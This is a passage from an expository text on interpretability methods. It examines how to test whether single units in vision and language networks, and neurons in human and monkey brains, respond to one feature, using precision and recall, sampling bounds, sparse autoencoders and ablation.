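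A common measure at the time was precision among the 60 photographs that activate a unit most. Zhou and colleagues (2015) had called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 75%. Unit 1199 in layer FC6 qualified as a monarch butterfly detector, since 59 of its top 60 photographs showed monarchs.

But the dataset contained 1,241 correctly classified monarchs, so those 59 amount to a recall of only 5%. The monarchs were spread over the unit's whole range of activation. Their mean was 39, compared with a maximum of 95, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all.

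Gale and colleagues also found the threshold that best separates each category from the rest. They measured separation by *informedness*, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate (the share of other images above the threshold). The butterfly unit scored 0.82 out of a possible 1, yet they report that more than 99% of the images above its threshold were not monarchs.

They call this 99% a false-alarm rate, but it is 1 minus precision, and the usual false-alarm rate must be much lower. Since 5.8% of the monarchs gave an activation of zero, recall is at most 94.2%, so with an informedness of 0.82 the false-alarm rate is at most about 12%. That is roughly 88,000 of the other 720,295 photographs, compared with fewer than 1,200 monarchs, so at most 98.7% of the images above the threshold lacked a monarch. This is slightly below the published figure but equally strong evidence against the label.

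The unit may look worse at this threshold than it would at another. Informedness gives equal weight to the two groups, even though only one photograph in 581 is a monarch, so it favours a low threshold that lets in many other images. The top-60 measure in effect sets a high threshold, which can miss monarchs that activate the unit less strongly. A plot of precision against recall at every threshold would show the trade-off.

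Their strictest measure was the share of a category's images that activate a unit more than any image outside the category does. The best unit in the three layers reached 8%, again for monarchs, so at least one photograph of something else activated it more than 92% of the monarch photographs did. Because a single mislabelled photograph could sharply lower this score, they also measured recall at 95% precision, which tolerates some errors, and saw a similar pattern.

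These scores don't show that the butterfly unit is polysemantic. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in monarchs than in other categories. If that feature were an orange and black pattern, for example, the unit could respond only to that pattern and still fail as a butterfly detector. The sample also leaves out every photograph that AlexNet misclassified. Images that AlexNet mistook for monarchs may well activate the unit strongly. If so, the precision on all photographs would be even lower.

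### Why a class average can mislead

Another measure compares averages. The class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, of a unit for class *A* is

(*μ*_A − *μ*_other)/(*μ*_A + *μ*_other),

where *μ*_A is the mean activation for images in the class and *μ*_other the mean for all other images. By this measure, AlexNet seems full of specialised units. In FC7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined scored above 0.9, but only 14 had a top-60 precision above 0.9.

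A unit can have a high index and still detect its preferred class very poorly. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 10 for one class and 1 across the other 999, with all classes the same size. Its index is (10 − 1)/(10 + 1) ≈ 0.82. The index would be the same if every image in the preferred class gave exactly 10, while 5% of the other images gave 20 and the rest gave zero, because the mean for the others would still be 1.

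With 1,000 images per class, all 1,000 images of the preferred class exceed a threshold of 10, but so do 49,950 others, so recall is 100% and precision is 2%. None of the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly belong to the preferred class, because the other images above the threshold activate it twice as strongly.

Similarly, the hidden unit in AlexNet with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had only 11 images of its preferred class among the 100 that activated it most, and another unit with a score of 0.93 had only one. Most images produce zero or near-zero activation in these units, so the average for the other classes stays low even when some images from those classes activate the units strongly.

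A unit can score high on the index for more than one class, so a high score doesn't show that the unit specialises in that class. In FC7, the average score was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was the orangutan, at 14%.

The index can also be too low. Gale and colleagues constructed an example of a unit that responded strongly to every class but slightly more to one. The images that activated it most all came from that class, yet its CCMAS was 0.06.

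Gale and colleagues found the same disagreement in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. This automatic method labels a unit by how well its active regions overlap with the pixels that people have marked as an object. In a sample of 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses, no unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most. The unit with the best overlap score in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had no buses in its top 100, although buses activated it three times as strongly as other images on average.

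These are old networks, and some units in more recent models do much better. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues tested a unit in the language model Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to JavaScript. It was one of what they call Rosetta neurons, units whose activations closely match those of a unit in a separately trained model. They took a collection of code in several programming languages and ranked its functions by how strongly each activated the unit. They then kept the highest-ranked functions until they had as much text as there was JavaScript in the collection.

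This selection had an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.98. A second unit that also responded to JavaScript, but had no match in the other model, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. Its examples suggest that it responded to web programming more generally. Dravid and colleagues found both units on one body of text and tested them on another, which makes the result more convincing. However, the test collection contained only code, so the test can't show whether the higher-scoring unit also responds to something in ordinary prose.

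### What it means to find nothing

If no unrelated input is found that drives the unit, how strongly this suggests the unit is selective depends on how many inputs were tested and how they were chosen.

If a random input has a probability *p* of driving the unit, the chance that none of *N* independent inputs does so is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*). For large *N*, this is close to −ln(0.05)/*N*, or about 3/*N*.

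Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet a set of 362 shapes. If the same number of random photographs produces no hits, the bound is 0.83%, so up to about 10,000 images in a collection of 1.2 million could still drive the unit. With 50,000 photographs and no hits, the bound falls to 0.006%, or 72 images in the same collection. A single hit raises the bound to about 4.7/*N*, where *N* is the number of photographs sampled.

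The same rule applies to precision. If a labeller checks 300 inputs chosen at random from those above a threshold and finds the feature in all of them, we can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the inputs above that threshold lack it.

The bound applies only to the population from which the sample was drawn. The 362 silhouettes were not a random sample of photographs, or of any other set of inputs that AlexNet normally processes. If a unit had responded to none of them, the calculation would give no upper limit on how often photographs drive it. Adding thousands more silhouettes would not change this. Near-duplicates cause a milder version of the problem, since 1,000 consecutive video frames contain far fewer than 1,000 independent images.

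Even a very low rate of responses to unrelated inputs can matter. If a unit in a language model responds to an unrelated topic on 0.006% of words, it will do so 60 million times in a trillion words of text.

### Selective neurons in people

Neuroscientists faced this problem with highly selective neurons. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, that each responded to many different pictures of one celebrity but not to about 100 pictures of other people and things. This could suggest that each neuron represents a single person.

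Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many other, untested things such a neuron would respond to. They used recordings of 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients, who saw an average of 88 images per session, to estimate the *sparseness*, *a*, the fraction of stimuli to which a neuron responds.

Waydo and colleagues started by treating every value of *a* from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a single neuron. If the neuron responds to *r* of *S* images, Bayes' rule then makes the probability of each value proportional to *a*ʳ(1 − *a*)^(*S* − *r*). For a neuron that responds to one image in 100, the most likely value of *a* is 1%, but values several times higher or lower remain plausible. To narrow the range, they combined the neurons in each session and then averaged the results over sessions.

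The average estimate was 0.54% when they counted only responses at least five standard deviations above the baseline, and 1.2% when they lowered the threshold to three. They put the most likely range at 0.2 to 1%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 distinct objects, 0.54% means each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them.

A neuron like this will usually seem to respond to only one thing. At a sparseness of 0.54%, there is a 62% chance that none of 88 images drives it, a 30% chance that exactly one does, and an 8% chance that two or more do. Nearly four in five of the neurons that respond at all would therefore respond to only one image, even though each has dozens of other effective stimuli that the patient never saw.

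The estimate assumes that all neurons are equally sparse. The model predicts about 16 responsive neurons in a typical session, but the recordings averaged eight, so some neurons may have had no part in representing the images. When Waydo and colleagues left out half the unresponsive neurons, the estimate rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. However, the experimenters had chosen celebrities, landmarks and relatives that the patients knew, which may have produced more responses than random objects would. Electrodes also tend to miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session. Waydo and colleagues considered these upward biases significant enough to call their result an upper bound.

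They also considered that the cells might signal how recent or familiar something is. In that case, a neuron might respond to only one or a few of perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking.

### A different concept in every dataset

A random sample can still mislead if it comes from the wrong dataset, as in the earlier example of a layer tested only on Python code. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a real case of this in BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018.

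"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" used 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's final layer produces 768 numbers at a marker placed before the first word of each sentence, and the paper treated each number as a neuron. It then examined the ten sentences from each source that gave a neuron its highest values.

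Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about what a song means. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag. Anyone using only one of these sources would have given the neuron a clear and confident label.

To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or because they strongly activated a neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups from neurons (20 of 25), but in only 14% of the random groups. The patterns usually changed with the source of the sentences, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. This average comes from a small number of annotated groups,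 but it shows that neuron 221 was not unique.

The most revealing control used random directions, each a sum of all 768 numbers with random weights. Annotators found patterns in 82% of the groups of top sentences for these directions. Coherent top sentences are therefore no evidence that training has given a neuron a special role, because random mixtures of neurons produce them just as often.

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's representation space, so the strongest sentences in one may not resemble the strongest in another. A simple linear classifier could tell most of the datasets apart. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, and the sentences with the ten highest values along almost any direction tend to come from a few of these groups. Third, people see patterns that may not exist. The six annotators differed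 widely, reporting between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

The neurons still carried some meaning. When Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five bands, the frequency of some words rose or fell steadily from the lowest band to the highest. This happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of the neuron and word pairs. If the bands were in random order, it would happen in any one dataset 1.7% of the time, so 1.9% across all four is far more than chance would produce. They found these patterns by looking at every level of activation, and doubted that the top ten sentences would have revealed them.

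Applying the same activation threshold to every dataset would make comparisons between them fairer. The ranges of a neuron's top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two datasets, so a sentence that ranked first in one might not have made the top ten in another. With a shared threshold, researchers can report precision separately for each dataset and include random directions as a baseline.

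### Searching with generative models

A random sample of 50,000 inputs is likely to miss any kind of input that occurs less than once in 50,000. Experimenters can search for such rare drivers directly with an image generator. They show a batch of generated images, measure the unit's responses, and use a search algorithm to produce variations on the images that drove it most strongly.

The result depends on which images the generator can make. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two such searches at once in each of 154 recording sessions in monkeys. One generator produces texture-like patterns without clear objects, and the other produces realistic pictures centred on an object. In V1, the texture search raised the firing rate in all ten sessions and the object search in none. In the posterior part of IT, the two searches succeeded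 about equally often, in 67 and 65 of 106 sessions. A failed search therefore doesn't rule out other drivers, and it gives no equivalent of the 3/*N* bound.

At one IT site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird-like creature on grass. Both images drove the site equally well. This could mean that the site responds to unrelated things, or that both images contain the same local feature, such as the curve of the bird's neck.

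Wang and Ponce compared the two explanations by mapping which parts of each image best predicted the response. The median correlation between maps was 0.13 for two images from the same site and almost zero for images from different sites. Average overall similarity, measured with an image network, was 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for images from different sites. They concluded that the neurons respond to shared local features, but left open the possibility of some superposition at certain moments of the response. The differences support that conclusion on average but are too small to confirm it for a particular site. A more direct test would be to crop the suspected feature from both images and show it alone.

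The search also has to stay close to natural inputs. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) freely adjusted an input vector to maximise the activation of each of 924 BERT neurons. These vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron averaged 1.3. Baeumel and colleagues argue that explanations based on words miss most of what a neuron encodes.

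But the optimised vectors were unlike real word embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the nearest word, so the large activations are a poor guide to what the neurons encode when BERT reads text.

People may also see nothing meaningful in generated images, or see something different from what is in the photographs that activate the unit. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers images that a generator had produced to activate AlexNet units. Only 3% of the FC6 units had images in which at least 80% of viewers saw a recognisable object or place, compared with 59% of the output units. When viewers agreed on an object for an FC6 unit, it matched the category of the photograph that activated the unit most strongly just 23% of the time.

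### Units judged and described by AI models

Inspecting images for thousands of units takes people a long time, so researchers now give much of this work to AI models. Dravid and colleagues compared Rosetta neurons with other units in vision models of different sizes. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each unit most, along with maps of where the unit was active, and asked whether the responses reflected one coherent visual feature. As model size increased, the share of units that GPT-5.4 judged to respond to a single feature rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

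This is a fair comparison between groups of units, and Dravid and colleagues advise reading it as a relative trend. It does not measure how many units respond to only one feature, because even a perfect judge can assess only the images it receives. The judge also wasn't blind, since it knew that every image had strongly activated the unit.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, added a test on new images. They studied 438 neurons in monkey V1 and 205 in V4 through a *digital twin*, a network trained to predict each neuron's response to an image. They used the twin to rank 1.2 million ImageNet photographs for each neuron. Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned the top 15 and condensed the captions into a short description of what drives the neuron. It did the same with the bottom 15 for neurons whose responses were not too sparse. An image generator then drew new pictures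 from the description, and a search over position, size and rotation found the best placement.

For 96% of the V4 neurons, the best new picture had a predicted response above the 95th percentile for photographs. Random photographs given the same adjustments passed this threshold for only 9%. At the 99th percentile, the figures were 84% and zero. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron also worked well in V4, where predicted responses fell below the 5th percentile for 98% of the neurons tested, compared with 13% for random photographs. These descriptions worked less well in V1, perhaps because fine differences in orientation and spacing are hard to put into words. The figures there were 57% and 24%.

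The comparison with random photographs is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, at least in the twin. Nobody showed the new pictures to a monkey in this experiment. The twin was trained on responses to natural images, so its predictions for generated ones could be wrong.

The test also can't detect other inputs that drive the unit. The 95th percentile is a modest standard, since 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs exceed it, and the description may fit only some of them. The unit that responds to curves, text and fur would pass, because the images that activate it most all show curves and a newly drawn curve would also activate it strongly.

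An AI model would be more useful here as a blind labeller. Given only a description and a stratified sample of images, it could mark where the named feature appears, and the researcher could compute precision and recall as before. Automated labelling would also make it practical to include far more images from the zero band.

Small errors matter most in that band. Suppose the model finds every curve in the earlier example but also reports one in 1% of the patches that have none. It would add about 9,700 false curves to the 30,100 real ones, and nearly three quarters of the false ones would be in the zero band. Precision at the 50% threshold would hardly change, but recall would fall from 30% to 23%. People can check a random sample of the model's labels in each band to estimate the error rates needed to correct both figures.

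## Separating features that share a unit

Sampling can produce a list of inputs that drive a unit, such as plate rims, street signs and fur. The list doesn't show whether these are separate features or share some property that the researcher has missed. The two explanations predict different responses to new inputs.

### One feature or several

The AlexNet unit that responds to monarch butterflies also responds to many other things. If its only feature is an orange and black pattern, it should respond to a tiger or a football scarf in those colours, but not to a monarch recoloured blue. If it has separate features for monarchs and, say, traffic cones, it should respond little to the scarf and might still respond to the blue monarch.

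For the unit that responds to curves, text and fur, the LIFE sign can test whether text drives the response only through curved letters, because all the letters in the sign are straight. If so, the sign alone should produce a response of zero, and adding it to the preferred curve should leave the response at 0.8. If text is a separate feature, the sign alone gives 0.7, and the sign and curve together give 1.7.

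Researchers need to name the single feature they think explains the unit's responses before running the test. Otherwise, they could fit all these results with a label like "curves or text", which lists two features as one. If several plausible single features fail, it becomes more likely that the unit responds to separate features, although someone may still think of a single feature that fits.

### Clustering the inputs that drive a unit

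Clustering can suggest candidates when the researcher has none. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, applied it to InceptionV3, a successor of InceptionV1, using 130 photographs from each ImageNet category. For each neuron (here, a whole channel) they studied in a late layer, they followed four steps:

1. Take the 100 photographs that activate the neuron most, and describe each by the average activation of all 2,048 channels in the layer.
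2. Merge the most similar photographs into groups, then merge similar groups, stopping at a chosen distance.
3. Regroup the photographs with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest group average. Remove outliers, then drop any group with fewer than five photographs.
4. Average the activity in each remaining group to get a direction in the layer's activation space.

The photographs for neuron 35 split into two groups, apples and sports scenes. A third group, of three net-like images, was too small to keep. Only 52 of the 100 photographs remained after the third step, so the two groups describe about half of the images that activated the neuron most.

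The number of groups also depends on the chosen distance threshold. Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes, which the method split into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral. With a larger threshold, the method merged the two groups. Clustering alone therefore can't show whether the neuron has one feature or two.

A more basic problem is that the layer's activity reflects the whole photograph, including parts that don't affect the unit. Suppose a unit responds only to red collars, and its top photographs show dogs and cats wearing them. Other units in the layer respond to dogs or to cats, so the photographs form two clusters even though the unit responds to only one feature.

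*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by clustering the contributions of earlier units (activation times weight). For the red-collar unit, the contributions would come from the same red-sensitive channels in both kinds of photograph, so they would form one cluster. DUNE then replaces the unit with one subunit per cluster and divides the original weights among them. The subunits always add up to the original pre-activation, so the network's output doesn't change.

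Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. They measured how similar each unit's top images were, and the subunits averaged 64.9, compared with 36.2 for the original units and 56.9 for the best sparse autoencoder. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, while the five sparse autoencoders with the most coherent features reduced it to between 81.3% and 82.9%.

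The evidence that the split is correct comes from the coherence of the images and from a second test, in which a one-concept description predicted the subunits' activations across the dataset better than it predicted those of the original units. The unchanged accuracy isn't evidence for the split, because dividing the weights at random would preserve the output just as well. A single concept can also produce different contributions. For example, a dog-head unit might use one set of channels for heads facing left and another for heads facing right.

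### An index of polysemanticity

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to use clustering to score polysemanticity. They took the 50 image patches that most activated each channel in two late stages of ResNet-50 and clustered them using CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text. Their index combines how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the dataset's category labels, and how clearly CLIP can name each one.

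Each measurement has a null baseline, the range of scores expected if the structure it tests for is absent. For category labels, Gupta and Kumar shuffled the cluster assignments. For names, they used text from an unrelated domain or shuffled the text. They converted each score to *z*, the number of standard deviations between it and the baseline average, and then to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score at chance level gives 0.5, so a unit at chance on all three measurements has an index of 0.5³ = 0.125. A unit two standard deviations above chance on all three has an index of 0.88³ = 0.68.

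The baseline for separation doesn't work as described. Gupta and Kumar applied the same random rotation to all the CLIP vectors, but a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so it can't remove clusters. Apart from small variations in the clustering algorithm, the rotated data should score the same as the original. Yet they report that the separation component distinguished real units from the null perfectly in the later stage, so the calculation may have differed from the description. A better baseline would cluster random patches, or artificial points drawn from a single broad cloud.

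The paper reports that the later stage's median score was above the earlier stage's 75th percentile, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth. However, two of the three components give higher scores to clusters that match object categories or have clear names, and the later layers of a classifier may have more of these clusters even if their units are no more polysemantic. A dog-face unit whose top patches split into Labradors and chihuahuas could score highly on category labels without having unrelated features.

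The ranking of units was also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking whose rank correlation with the original was only about 0.42. The overall separation from the null is also unclear, because the AUROC (the chance that a real unit scores higher than a null one) is 0.599 in the text but 0.987 in the table. It is about 0.99 in the introduction, so 0.599 is probably a typo.

For ten high-scoring units, Gupta and Kumar also replaced the patch that activated the unit most. Another patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15 relative to the unit's typical range, while patches from the unit's other cluster and random patches both lowered it significantly. This suggests that the content of a patch affects the unit, but it is weak evidence for two features, because if both clusters drive the unit, patches from either should activate it much more than random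 ones. The surrounding image may have interfered, so a clearer test would paste patches from both clusters, and random patches, onto the same neutral background.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides a response

Clustering the top images assigns each one to a single group, although an image may contain several features. A *sparse autoencoder* instead describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. It approximates the list of activations *x* as

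*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where each *d* is a direction, with one entry per unit, and each *f* says how strongly that direction is present. The learned variables *f* are called *latents*. The encoder computes each one from *x* with a weighted sum and a ReLU, and the dictionary usually has several times as many latents as the layer has units. In the standard version, training minimises

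‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages having many active latents, and a larger *λ* discourages it more strongly. The directions have length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making *f* smaller and *d* longer.

In the earlier pair of units, the first responds to curves, text and fur, and the second only to text and fur. A patch containing both the preferred curve and text gives activations of 1.7 and 0.7. If the dictionary contains a curve direction, (1, 0), and a direction shared by text and fur, (0.71, 0.71), these activations equal 1.0 times the curve direction plus 0.99 times the shared direction. The curve therefore contributes 1.0 of the first unit's 1.7, and the text contributes 0.7.

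The penalty can also lead to the wrong dictionary. It is *λ* × 1.99 for the two latents above, but would be only *λ* × 1.84 for a single latent pointing directly at (1.7, 0.7). If curves and text often appeared together, the autoencoder might therefore learn a "curve with text" latent, even if the network treats the two as separate features.

### A neuron for two curves

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. Curve-detecting neurons in layer mixed3b had already been studied in detail, so the latents could be compared with them. In the part of this layer that contains most of the curve detectors, the dictionary had eight latents per channel.

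Some neurons in this layer, called double curve detectors, respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton found that one of them split mainly into three latents, two that each respond to one of the curves and one that still responds to both. Gorton numbers this neuron 359 in the text but 349 in a figure caption. Anyone repeating the analysis should test both neurons with curves at every orientation and check which one's response has two peaks.

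The sweep has to cover all 360 degrees for curves. A straight bar looks the same after a 180-degree turn, so the usual range for bars is 0 to 170 degrees. If the neuron's peaks were at 60 and 240 degrees, an experimenter using that range would find only the peak at 60 and call the neuron a single-curve detector.

Gorton suspected that the remaining double-curve latent was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties. The double-curve latent's maximum activation fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve latents rose.

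A small example shows why this could happen. Suppose a left curve activates one unit, a right curve activates another, and both activate a shared double-curve unit, with every active unit at a value of 1. With one latent per unit, a left curve activates two latents, and the penalty is *λ* × 2. With one latent per whole pattern, it activates only one, and the penalty is *λ* × 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly, so the second has the lower total loss, and it doesn't need a latent that copies the double-curve unit.

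The trend would be harder to explain if the remaining latent represented both curves appearing together. In the same example, the penalty for that combination would be *λ* × 2.45 with its own latent and *λ* × 2.83 with two single-curve latents, so a higher *λ* should favour keeping the combined latent. Gorton's interpretation is therefore plausible, but the result shows only which description is sparser, not whether later layers treat the two curves differently.

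Gorton also found latents for curve orientations that no known neuron covered. The latents responded to these orientations in tests with synthetic curves of many orientations and radii, but this doesn't establish that the network has a separate feature for each one. A curve halfway between two neurons' preferred orientations may activate both moderately, and an autoencoder can assign a latent to that combination.

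Orientation is continuous, so the number of latents that represent it may depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose the layer represents orientation as a point on a circle of radius 1, and only one latent can be active at a time. With eight evenly spaced latents, every point is within 22.5 degrees of a latent, and the largest squared error is sin²(22.5°) = 0.15. With 24 latents, the largest squared error is 0.02. So a larger dictionary produces more "curve detectors" without any change in the network.

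Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Their autoencoders trained on points from a circle kept improving as they spread dozens of latents around it. When the strength of the feature also varied, which may be more realistic, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension. In an autoencoder trained on mixed3b, a meaningful fraction of latents pointed in almost the same direction as another latent. These could be covering continuous features or simply be duplicates, and Michaud and colleagues left open whether real autoencoders keep improving by adding latents to the same feature or stop after a few.

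The direction of each new curve latent would help show what it represents. If the largest entries belong to neighbouring curve neurons, the latent probably represents an orientation between theirs. Large entries for units with no curve label would be better evidence of a feature that the original neuron survey missed.

### Latents that change between runs

Gorton described the work as a very early report and presented examples, not a systematic survey. Later studies, mostly on language models, tested how much the latents depend on the autoencoder itself.

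Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and dictionary direction both matched the same latent in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Overlap was lower with larger dictionaries and when more latents could be active at once. In networks trained to solve differential equations, *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched latents from different runs.

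Gorton's autoencoders may be less affected because they use an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that such autoencoders were more stable than those with the newer TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) also reports a more encouraging result on dictionary size. In early layers of a chemistry network, over 80% of the latents in a smaller dictionary matched one in a larger dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

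Unstable latents may also matter less than you would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because they compared only dictionary directions. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents.

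The unstable latents also occupied similar regions of activation space in different runs. Two autoencoders can divide the same region along different axes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a related explanation for continuous concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. Their tuning curves showed that autoencoders split some parts of a concept into unnecessarily narrow ranges and covered others with several overlapping latents. On this view, researchers should interpret groups of latents together.

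This supports the autoencoder as a description of a layer, but it weakens claims about individual latents. If different runs divide a polysemantic unit's response in different ways, we can't determine from one run how many features the unit has. Researchers should train several autoencoders with different seeds, dictionary sizes and penalties, and report which parts of the split recur across runs.

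### Testing a latent like a unit

Even a split that recurs may not match the network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activity from 3,200 known features, each a direction in 100 dimensions, then trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 latents each. When all the features were equally common, one kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Another, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43%, and the other three kinds recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

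Nobody has a list of the true features in a real network, so researchers often judge latents by how well people or AI models can describe them. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B with versions whose directions or activation patterns stayed random or close to random. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while the fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

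One of these baselines is only partly random, because its directions could change during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. A direction within that limit can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The baseline could therefore have learned a good deal about such features, so its high scores don't prove that the trained autoencoders learned nothing.

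Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder and also got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Latents in a random model may still be selective for real patterns in the text, just as units in untrained networks can be selective for number. But a clear description of a latent is not evidence that the model learned that feature, so Heap et al. recommend routine comparisons with random baselines.

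A curve latent therefore needs the same checks as a curve neuron, including a full orientation sweep, tests on natural images, and a blind, weighted sample from every level of activation. Gorton inspected examples from ten activation ranges but didn't report precision or recall.

A specialised latent can take over part of a general latent's role and so lower the general latent's recall. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words starting with L, which may not activate on "lion" if another latent represents that word. Similarly, a general curve latent could miss plate rims because the dictionary has a separate latent for them. Its recall would then be low even if the two latents together detected every curve, so researchers should also measure their combined recall.

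## Testing causal claims by ablation and intervention

The checks so far leave the network unchanged. A unit could respond to curves with excellent precision and recall but have no effect on later layers, and a unit with poor precision could be essential. Calling a unit a curve detector usually implies the causal claims that curves make it respond, which we can test by changing the image, and that its response affects the output, which we can test by changing the unit.

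### Changing the feature or changing the unit

An experimenter can test whether text drives the unit that responds to curves, text and fur by painting out the lettering in a photograph of a shop front and leaving everything else unchanged. If the patch also contains the preferred curve, the response should fall from 1.7 to 0.8. This is better evidence than comparing photographs with and without text, because shop signs also have straight frames and bright colours, which might be driving the unit instead.

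Adding lettering to a blank wall, the reverse edit, raises the response from 0 to 0.7. The unit's weight on text is 0.9 in both edits, but the response changes by different amounts because the pre-activation on the blank wall starts at −0.2, so the first 0.2 of the increase only brings it to zero. It therefore makes sense to try each edit on many natural backgrounds and to record pre-activations as well.

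Every edit also changes something besides the feature. Painting out a sign leaves a smooth patch with edges, so the experimenter should also paint out an equal area without text and compare the effects. Sentences are easier to edit cleanly. For example, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, paired each true statement with a false one that had the same subject and wording but a different attribute, such as one that placed a landmark in the wrong city.

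Neither tuning curves nor edits to the input can show whether the network uses the unit. To test that, the experimenter has to change the unit's activation while keeping the input the same. *Ablation* removes the unit's contribution, and *activation patching* replaces its activation with the one recorded on another input.

Combining the two kinds of intervention shows how much of a feature's effect passes through the unit. Suppose painting out the lettering in a photograph lowers the network's score for "shop" from 10 to 6. The experimenter then reruns the edited photograph with the unit held at its value for the original, and the score is 7. About 1 of the 4 points lost therefore passes through the unit, and the other 3 pass through other paths in the network.

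### What to put in the unit's place

An ablated unit must still pass some number to the next layer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several choices for that number. *Zero ablation* uses 0, and *mean ablation* uses the unit's average over a dataset. *Resample ablation* uses the unit's value on a randomly chosen input, while *counterfactual ablation* uses its value on a matched input. *Optimal ablation* uses a constant found by optimisation.

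On the 10,000 natural patches from the earlier example, the mixed unit's mean activation is 0.052. Mean ablation lowers the activation by about 0.75 on each curve and raises it by 0.052 on each of the 9,200 patches that don't activate the unit. Over the whole dataset, the changes sum to zero. If a later layer adds the activation to a score, the average effect of mean ablation on that score is also zero, however much the network relies on the unit, so the experimenter has to look at the size of the change on each input.

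Resampling gives the same average change, but it inserts a zero 92% of the time and a strong response unrelated to the image the rest of the time.

Neither zero ablation nor mean ablation is always less disruptive. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that mean ablation damaged a convolutional network significantly more than zero ablation did. This is probably because a ReLU unit often outputs zero but may rarely output its mean, as with the mean of 0.052 here.

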